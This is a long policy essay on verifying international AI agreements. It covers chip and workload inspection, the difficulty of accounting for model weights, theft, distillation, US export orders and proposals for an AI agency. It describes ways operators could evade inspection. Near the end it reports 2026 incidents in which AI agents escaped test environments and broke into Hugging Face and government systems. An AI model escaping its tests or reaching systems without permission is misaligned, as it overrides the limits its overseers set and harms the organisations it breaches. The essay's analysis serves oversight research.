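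An operator can also exaggerate how long permitted work takes. If a job needs 75 days and the operator declares 100, a quarter of the chips' time is free for something else. To catch this, inspectors would need to know how efficiently a given job can run on given hardware, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

### Checking what the chips did

The most direct check is to repeat some of the work. The operator keeps records of each job, including the code, the data and copies of the weights saved during the job. Inspectors choose parts of the work at random, run them again and see whether the results match the records. They don't have to repeat much, for the same reason that they can check a large stock of chips with a small sample. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks give a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who has falsified one record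 in a thousand, however many records there are.

In practice, the same calculation can give slightly different results each time, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order and each addition involves rounding. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat may be able to hide something in them. An operator might also write code that looks innocent in the parts inspectors rerun. Inspectors also need a computer that both sides trust to report the results correctly without leaking the developer's secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list building one as work still to be done.

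Chips could instead log their own activity. Many already have a feature called secure boot, which is meant to let them run only approved system software, and that software could keep the log. Baker and colleagues think this would give inspectors the fullest view of what a chip does. But they expect a capable government could break the current versions, and a government might not trust security features in chips that a rival's companies designed.

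Inspectors could also attach their own devices outside the chips to record the data passing between chips or to measure electrical power. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could expose a determined government, which could disguise training as other work, but they think the method might be feasible if inspectors were allowed to see the code for a while. Researchers have begun to test whether power readings can reveal what chips are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) refers to a set of recordings of the current that Nvidia's H200 chips draw, including some made while training was hidden inside work declared as serving customers.

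Scher and Thiergart suggest making large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them. A data centre would be divided into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A thousand-word answer to a customer is a few kilobytes and passes easily through a slow link, but an update to a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 2 terabytes. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would never see the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising and think it needs only minor changes to existing technology. However, methods for training across distant sites reduce how much data the chips have to exchange, so they would also help a cheat get round the slow links.

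The checks closest to being ready depend on people. Inspectors can visit declared data centres and install cameras. Interviews and whistleblowers might expose forbidden work there, just as they might expose a hidden data centre, but how often they would succeed is equally uncertain. If nothing else convinces a rival, a government can switch its chips off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. This is easy to verify, but the government loses the use of the chips.

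Specialists disagree about how hard this is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors could control known data centres with high confidence, and think finding hidden ones is the part most likely to fail. Their confidence depends partly on being able to shut a site down when monitoring leaves doubts, and they set aside legal and political objections. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. Baker and colleagues agreed in July 2025 that the technical methods could probably be circumvented unless much more work was done on them, although they found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. Their study covers only violations that use thousands of chips for several months. At sixfold progress, the 32,000-chip run would drop below that scale within two years.

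### What would correspond to a strategic point

AI developers have more to fear from inspections revealing trade secrets than West German and Japanese fuel companies did. A competitor who learned how a company pressed its fuel pellets still had to build a factory to make them. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, AI developers would declare their weights, code and data, which are the core of their business.

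The Karlsruhe method of measuring uranium at a factory's doors worked because the factory couldn't change the amount, and the amount was all the inspectors needed to know. Computing has no such quantity. The data that enters and leaves a building doesn't show how many operations the chips performed in between. Inspectors can use a power meter to estimate an upper limit on that number without seeing any code, but this isn't enough if they need to know which work the chips did, which developers often want to keep secret.

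Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway for all the data going in and out of a data centre, which could serve as a strategic point. The gateway calculates a "fingerprint" of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data and that nobody can use to reconstruct the data. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick a fingerprint and demand the data behind it. That data goes to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work without showing it to the inspectors.

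Neither side has to trust a chip the other supplied. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only fingerprints get out. The gateway also rewrites the labels on each data packet and evens out the timing, because an operator could hide a message in either.

The gateway would make it hard to get a model out through the cables unnoticed, but it would not stop the forbidden training run that produced it. Someone could still carry the model out on a disk, just as uranium could leave a fuel factory by a back door, so inspectors would have to watch the building too. A government might also be content to use the model inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but their paper describes only a design.

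Inspectors also need a way to examine a developer's secrets without learning them. With a technique called confidential computing, the developer and the inspectors each supply encrypted data to a program that both have approved. The hardware is supposed to run only that program and release only the answer. If each answer is just "pass" or "fail", a thousand tests can reveal at most a thousand bits, or 125 bytes, a negligible part of a large model.

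The UK's AI Security Institute has used this technique in a trial with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run safety tests confidentially. This is encouraging, but the participants were cooperating, and a treaty would need hardware that can withstand governments trying to break it to hide a violation or steal a model. The hardware would also have to work at full scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that current versions don't yet support jobs spread over several AI chips, while training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands.

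West Germany and Japan had the Karlsruhe method to rely on before they ratified the NPT. Governments asked to open their AI data centres would probably want a similar solution first. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot projects and paying experts to try to defeat the equipment before any treaty depends on it.

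## Model weights as the thing to be counted

A count of chips can't show what the chips computed, so inspectors might instead count the files of weights that the computing produces. Producing the weights accounts for most of a model's cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control office, explains that a model's basic design and code are often public or open to reverse engineering, and that reverse engineering them may be much easier than training new weights.

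The file is small for something so expensive. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

### A theft that leaves the books balanced

Suppose a company declares three copies of a model, two in data centres and one in a backup store. It makes no more copies and deletes none, so inspectors should find three at the end of the year. During the year an employee copies the backup onto a drive and takes the drive home. The inspectors still find three copies, and the material unaccounted for is

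MUF = (3 + 0 − 0) − 3 = 0.

If the employee had taken one of three containers of plutonium, the MUF would have been one container.

Better instruments might help at a reprocessing plant, but here the measurement is already exact. All three files are complete, and the theft doesn't change anything the inspectors measure.

AI companies don't keep a fixed number of copies of a model's weights. A company with many customers loads the weights into groups of chips across its data centres, and adds or removes copies as demand changes. It could log each copy it makes, but a thief with enough access to copy the file might also be able to avoid the log.

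Weights, like pathogens, therefore fail the test of conservation. They are also hard to detect, because a drive that holds them gives off no distinctive signal and an encrypted copy looks like random data to anyone without the key. Weights are scarce only while their developer keeps them secret, because anyone who gets a copy can supply everyone else at almost no cost.

Making the first copy of the weights is difficult because it takes something like the 32,000-chip training run. But inspectors would verify that run by watching the chips, and once the file exists, it can spread no matter how hard it was to make.

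### Registers and fingerprints

An agency could still keep a register of trained models. For each model above some threshold, developers would report how much computing it took and who was responsible for guarding it. Inspectors could compare the register with the chip accounts, since a large training run that produced no registered model would need explaining. In nuclear terms, the register would record production fairly well but could not show losses.

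A register based on training compute would also miss some capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. That is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far below the American states' 10^26. Yet it scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, against 150 for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from August 2025. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train, though it labels that estimate speculative.

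Inspectors could identify the models on the register using cryptographic fingerprints like those in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway. A matching fingerprint would confirm that the model a company runs is the one it submitted for safety tests. Inspectors wouldn't need to read the weights, but they would need to trust the computer that calculates the fingerprint.

The fingerprint is much less useful for finding stolen copies. If a thief changes one weight out of a trillion by a tiny amount, the model behaves the same but its fingerprint no longer matches. Developers also change weights for innocent reasons, such as rounding them to save memory or training the model further for a particular job. If inspectors obtained a suspect file, they could compare its weights with the original's, and a lightly altered copy would look very similar. But they would have to find the file first, and a careful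 thief could make the comparison harder by rearranging the model's internal parts without changing its answers.

### Guarding the file

Protecting model weights from theft is a form of custody, which is different from accountancy. At a plutonium store, guards try to prevent theft, and inspectors weigh the plutonium to find out whether the guards failed. Model weights have no such second check, so the accounts will never reveal a theft that the guards missed.

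In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation RAND, defined five levels of security for model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), describes the highest level as one that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, who have the resources of a state and expertise years ahead of anything public. The paper is a first attempt to turn that aim into a standard for data centres. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project in which more than 50 participants, including AI companies and chip suppliers, are planning how to reach this level. The project covers break-ins, disloyal staff and tampered equipment as well as hacking.

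Companies seem to be well short of it. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, gives an outside, unaudited estimate that the leading ones are at about level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not governments. The article also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. The incident suggests that access to even a closely held model can be poorly guarded, although using a model is not the same as copying its weights.

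METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the security of model weights among the elements of twelve companies' policies, so an agency would already have commitments to audit. Its inspectors could check locks and staff vetting, or hire hackers to attempt a theft. They would learn how well a company guards its weights now, but not whether someone had already copied them.

A more mechanical safeguard is to limit how much data can leave the data centre. An ordinary connection of one gigabit a second can send a terabyte in a little over two hours. But if the data centre answers 10 million questions a day at 5 kilobytes per answer, its legitimate traffic is only 50 gigabytes a day. If equipment at the exit enforces a limit close to that, a thief who hides stolen data in 1 per cent of the traffic would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to copy a one-terabyte file.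 At a billion answers a day, the same theft would take only 20 days. The limit therefore works best for models that few people use, such as those a company hasn't released. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their weights, which leaves nothing to guard. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) named GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as open models that could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue.

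Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The gap was six months if the open model had to have the higher score. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, and companies don't always release their best closed models.

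Estimates for hacking ability are similar. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was four to seven months behind. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the same model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

Even perfect custody of the closed models would therefore keep a given capability from spreading widely for only perhaps half a year, if these gaps persist. That time could be valuable to defenders. In another Epoch study, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,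 it didn’t* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it, but also quotes the objection that attackers can change tactics faster than a hospital can.

The US rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as JD Supra explains. It exempted open weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This was sensible, since there is little point in restricting a model's export when anyone can download a better one. But developers in other countries could shrink the list of controlled models by releasing more powerful open ones.

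### Copying the ability without the file

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. The second model has its own weights, so its fingerprint won't match the original's, and comparing the two files may not show any copying.

Limits on outgoing data don't do much to stop someone from copying a model's abilities through its answers. A million answers of 5 kilobytes each total 5 gigabytes, half a per cent of the one-terabyte file, and they go out as ordinary replies to customers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way.

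Distillation is less useful to a copier than stealing the weights. The copier still has to train a model, which takes chips, and the result may be weak at anything the questions didn't cover. The developer can also look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, though a copier can spread them over many accounts. Preventing distillation depends on controlling who may use the model and how much they may use it.

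### The American order of June 2026

The US government briefly imposed a control of this kind on Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

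Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, based on a copy of his letter). The order followed a report of a way around Fable's safeguards, and CNN traced that report to Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to delay the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

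Two weeks later the department let Anthropic supply Mythos to a list of approved organisations. In its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department said that officials had evaluated "diversion risks". On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control office, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

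Despite the word "diversion", none of this resembled nuclear safeguards. Officials restricted who could send the models questions. They did not ask how many copies of the weights existed, and a count would not have helped, because they worried about the wrong people using copies that Anthropic still held. The *Harvard Law Review* essay questions whether the order was lawful, because export rules cover the release of a technology and a customer who types a question never sees the weights.

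The 2025 rule had controlled the weights themselves, but the government announced that it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a new rule formally removed the control on weights in November 2026.

The June order withdrew the models quickly. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown that night. It could do this because the models ran on computers it controlled. Nobody could have withdrawn GLM-5.3 this way, because its users have their own copies. A control on access therefore works only while the weights remain in custody.

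### Whether a stolen copy is any use without chips

A thief who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them. If inspectors have a good account of the chips, it may not matter that they can't count the weights. I think this is the best reply to the copying problem, and it is partly right.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 13 of them can hold a one-terabyte model, and 16 leave some memory free for running it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Even under this rule, the strictest proposed, a thief could legally own enough hardware to run one copy of a very large stolen model. The thief would also avoid the training run, which is the step inspectors are most likely to notice.

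But the thief couldn't run the model on a large scale. The 32,000 chips that trained it could run 2,000 copies at 16 chips each. A limit on chips gives real protection against dangers that require an enormous amount of work at once, such as automating a whole research programme or attacking thousands of companies. It gives very little when a few good answers are enough, as with help on one weapon or one break-in. The Firefox attacks, at $1,000 each, are of this second kind.

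Renting chips is another way to get them, and the American rule of November 2026 addresses this. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop buyers from evading chip controls by using data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Holland & Knight gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure of chip speed. An H100 rates about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. The limit would constrain a large operation, but 750 H100s could still run more than 40 copies of the one-terabyte model.

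The reply is weakest for small models. A model with 30 billion weights, rounded to half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card, which registers of AI chips would leave out. Such models are much less capable than the largest ones of the same date, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up with the performance of the best models within a year or less. If that is still true, counting chips can limit the use of a new capability for about a year before people can run something similar at home.

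## Whether an AI agency needs a countable stock

Many inspectorates work without counting a stock. A food inspector can close a dirty kitchen without knowing how much flour there is in the country, but can't vouch for kitchens that nobody has registered. The IAEA's accounts help somewhat with undeclared sites, because they make secret plants harder to supply. Whether an AI agency needs a count therefore depends on what governments want it to tell them.

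### Chips, laboratories or published information

Belfield proposes two linked institutions. An International AI Agency would check how each country regulates its most advanced developers, and help members share in the research and its benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to countries the agency had not certified. The chip register is part of this agreement. The agency would start by testing models, and would begin trial inspections of data centres only in the last of its five phases. So although the scheme depends on chips, much of the inspection would cover national regulation and models.

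The draft treaty that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends much more on the chips. Article VII would have a new agency continuously check on site how operators use their declared chips. If the agency decided that its methods couldn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. The IAEA, by contrast, let the fuel factory at Tokai keep operating for years while its material unaccounted for (MUF) grew. The treaty's rule would make up for weak instruments, but a government that signed would be letting the agency shut down its data centres without evidence of cheating.

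Other proposals would send inspectors to the companies that build the models. British and American government institutes already test leading models under voluntary agreements. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, asks why the other 191 UN members shouldn't have the same assurance. He wants the UN to have technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. An American plan from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would place independent examiners inside companies, as regulators do at major banks and nuclear power plants. The same month, Martin and Kelly argued in Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that outsiders can verify and audit a model's development. Leading companies have begun giving independent evaluators the same access as staff, according to [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a UN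 Foundation newsletter.

An examiner inside a company could notice things that counting chips would miss, such as Brundage's example of a company disabling an important safety feature because it was slowing an effort to automate AI research. But examiners see only the companies that let them in. Brundage thinks an agency could feasibly track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but that the top hundred would be much harder. Testing models also has no equivalent of a balanced account. If testers fail to get a dangerous answer from a model, the model may be safe, or the testers may not have found the right question.

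Examiners also need a legal right to enter. Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes but AI companies are not answering* points out that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants, can't compel a company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for review. The OPCW has chemicals to inspect, but that gives it no authority over AI companies.

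The least demanding option is to collect information that is already public or that companies volunteer. Krawec took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries and looked for an AI counterpart to each. One of the IAEA's tools is a database that searches the web twice a day for news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear work. Software tags each item by country and plant, and analysts correct the mistakes. Researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission, so Krawec rates it as highly feasible. She gives a medium rating to voluntary reports, which depend on companies' goodwill, and the lowest rating to hardware inventories.

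These ratings measure only how easily somebody could start, not how much they would learn. Inventories rate low mainly because no agency exists, so their rating is weak evidence against founding one. The IAEA uses public information only as a supplement. Krawec thinks its system works because analysts compare governments' declarations with inspectors' findings and information from other sources. Without declarations or inspections, analysts would mostly be comparing companies' announcements with other people's comments on them.

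There is still a case for starting small. The IAEA had existed for more than a decade before it began inspecting whole countries under the NPT. According to a note on *Article III* in *If Anyone Builds It*, AI has no such body, so a treaty would have to create one. An agency that began with model tests and incident reports could hire specialists and earn some trust before it had to count chips.

### Objections to the nuclear model

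Afina and Lewis reject the comparison because AI has no counterpart to a bomb's special materials, which they add leave measurable traces. They think AI would be difficult if not impossible to contain, especially as more developers release open models. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely for a similar reason, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

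This is right about weights and traces but less convincing about chips. Brundage considers the chip supply chain much easier to monitor than the nuclear one, and notes that there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. His comparison makes chips look a little easier to monitor than they are, because it sets companies that make a product against countries that own a weapon. But TSMC and ASML are still hard for a developer to avoid.

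Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made a longer case in AI Frontiers, based partly on how widely people use the technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI can be useful in almost any business. An agency could not hope to inspect all of AI. Belfield's answer is to inspect only the largest training runs, which he expected to involve five to ten big companies. That makes the job manageable as long as the largest runs produce the dangers governments care about.

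Horowitz and Kahn object mainly that AI has no excludable input. They see the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere, and they doubt that chips will stay scarce enough for that. They add that if open models are good enough for most business and military purposes, governments will have less reason to build up large stocks of controlled chips.

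Belfield concedes much of this. He assumes that the best models will keep needing more computing, and says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to train across scattered sites. Both are happening to some degree, so the disagreement is largely about how long the chokepoint will last. Ten years would give an agency time to build on it, but if it disappears in three, governments might still be negotiating.

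The objection about excludability is a serious problem for the Secure Chips Agreement, which is itself an export cartel. It matters much less for examiners who sit inside a company and read its test results, because they don't need to deny anyone access to anything.

Horowitz and Kahn also contrast a first nuclear weapon, which increases a country's power abruptly, with AI, which becomes more useful gradually. This makes it hard to choose a significant quantity for AI, but it doesn't prevent inspection. Missiles also add to a country's strength gradually, and the INF Treaty avoided the need to set a threshold by banning a whole class of them. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might one day give its creator a lasting advantage, but they consider the concept unproven.

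If AI did have such a sharp step, inspectors might have very little warning of it. Brundage borrows the term "breakout time", which in nuclear policy means the time between deciding to build a weapon and having one. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed for a breakout time of about a year. He thinks the equivalent in AI could conceivably be hours or even seconds for some changes, though it might also be months. Annual stocktaking would be too infrequent to give warning of a change that takes hours.

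Afina and Lewis also doubted the need for so much control. They wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and that talk of one distracted from harms people were already suffering. They added that moving too fast to control the technology could itself do harm. The incidents of 2026, in which AI systems broke out of their tests, weaken this objection but do not refute it, since nobody has reported a catastrophe.

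As alternatives, Afina and Lewis suggest something like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to oversee the release of AI products, and an international body like the UN's climate panel to gather evidence. Horowitz and Kahn add the International Civil Aviation Organization. The *[Re]Group Playbook* newsletter also prefers aviation to nuclear energy as a model, because nuclear technology began in restricted facilities, whereas AI, like flying, is already part of daily life.

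None of these bodies depends on a countable stock. However, drug companies give the FDA their data because they need its approval to sell in the United States, and an international agency would lack that power. An AI agency would need comparable leverage over those who refuse to cooperate. Governments could provide it by closing their markets to models the agency hadn't examined, or by withholding chips, which doesn't require accounting for every chip.

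### What an agency could offer

Atoms for Peace offered reactors and fuel in return for inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), a set of case studies, finds the same approach at the OPCW, which helps its members use chemistry peacefully. In AI, the closest counterpart to reactors and fuel is computing power. At a summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of GPUs to give countries a basic level of computing power (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Guterres has also proposed a fund to help countries develop their own AI expertise, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

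Neither proposal, as reported, makes inspection a condition. A government might reasonably accept inspectors at a shared data centre it could not have afforded alone. The pool would also be easy to inspect, since the agency could help design it. But this arrangement would repeat a weakness of 1957, when the countries that wanted help had little to inspect. Their membership would still help, because a company or government looking for somewhere to hide a data centre would prefer a country outside the system.

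An AI agency could also offer access to the best models. The American order of June 2026 showed that one government could withdraw such access from the whole world, and Accascina reports that European officials were openly frustrated at depending on Washington's decisions. An agency that could guarantee access to models it had tested would have something many governments want. The United States would have to give up some of its control first, and open models would reduce the value of the guarantee.

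Another difficulty, according to Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, is that governments in developing countries perceive the risks of AI differently from the few countries that lead its development (interview with Goldberg, *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*). Countries can still strike a bargain, as they did in 1957, when those receiving nuclear technology mostly wanted electricity, whatever the superpowers feared. But an agency that talked only about rogue superintelligence would have trouble recruiting members.

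Companies could also gain from an agency. The *[Re]Group Playbook* newsletter cites a warning from the International Chamber of Commerce that differing national AI standards are already raising the cost of doing business. A developer might welcome one set of tests that every government accepted. Accascina adds that companies already submit to voluntary testing partly because they can cite it as a credential. An agency could offer this bargain without a chip register, but governments would have to trust its tests.

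The United States and China are much harder to attract. They already have chips and models, and the NPT exempted its five nuclear-weapon states from most inspection. But each lacks assurance about the other. Brundage suggests auditing everyone with very large amounts of computing power against a minimum standard, so that nobody feels forced to abandon caution to keep up. The INF Treaty is a better precedent for this than the IAEA. AMC Insights (2026) describes American inspectors checking every truck that left a Soviet missile plant, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

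That precedent has limits. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The INF Treaty left both countries with substitutes, since they kept missiles they could launch from aircraft and submarines. The paper asks governments to reconsider an international monopoly on advanced AI, similar to the one the Acheson–Lilienthal group proposed for atomic energy. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, but it would require governments to give up some sovereignty, which they refused to do in 1946.

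An agreement to inspect would ask for less than an agreement to stop, but some in the United States oppose any limits. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. President Donald Trump opposes binding rules, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections, so they would need a good number of Republican votes. Wiblin thinks narrower measures could pass, including mandatory incident reports to Congress.

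*Verification methods for international AI agreements* predicts that governments will allow about as much inspection as they think the danger warrants. On that view, the American and Chinese positions could change if something frightened both governments.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 were shocks

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, could hack. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that investigated, found that about 700 agents had taken part. The UN's scientific panel on AI called the episode "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Anthropic reported that its systems had also reached other organisations'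 computers during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health statistics site, though a later review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data.

These events were alarming but not catastrophic, so they could count as shocks if they changed what a government was willing to do, as the Chinese nuclear test of 1964 did.

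The clearest candidate for such a change came on 21 September, about ten weeks after the breach, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 endorsers, including the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. More than 30 countries later backed the call. The signatories reject a slowdown in AI research (Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026)), so they want oversight without the limits the draft treaties would impose.

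The statement cites AI systems that had recently bypassed test safeguards and entered real systems without permission. Støre, who compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, said that concerns expressed by representatives of AI companies had prompted the initiative (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). The two explanations are compatible, since the incidents may have caused the companies' concerns. But Guterres had also cited the developers' warnings in 2023, when there was no such breach to point to.

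The idea was older. Altman had called for a "simple framework" for governing advanced AI on 2 July, before the breach, and Hall's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* argued that month for an international AI agency as UN meetings on AI took place in Geneva. The incidents probably brought support to an existing proposal, as happened with the nuclear exporters' trigger list in 1974.

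There is less sign that the incidents changed American policy. Leicht reports in *Locked Down* that in August, after the breach, the US government declined to publish a long-awaited framework on access to the most advanced models. In September Trump called technology leaders together, and they adopted a voluntary code of conduct (Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*). The Associated Press reported that this White House accord provides for internal controls and an external auditor. Officials had already been working with companies on voluntary standards, according to Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, so the incidents may have affected the accord's timing more than its content.

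The United States and China also agreed that month to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, and the American announcement included a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios. The channel would make sense as a response to the summer's events, but neither government has published internal records of its reasons like those that show what moved Johnson in 1964. The channel also gives neither country a right to inspect the other.

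At Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, ahead of a larger UN dialogue in May 2027. So far, the incidents seem to have shocked AI companies and the governments of countries that don't lead in AI. The two governments whose consent matters most have agreed to talk, but neither has agreed to international inspection.

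The incidents also suggest that inspectors would have been useful inside the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models, so even a perfect register of chips would not have shown that anything was wrong. An examiner at either company could have asked before the test whether the agents could reach the internet.
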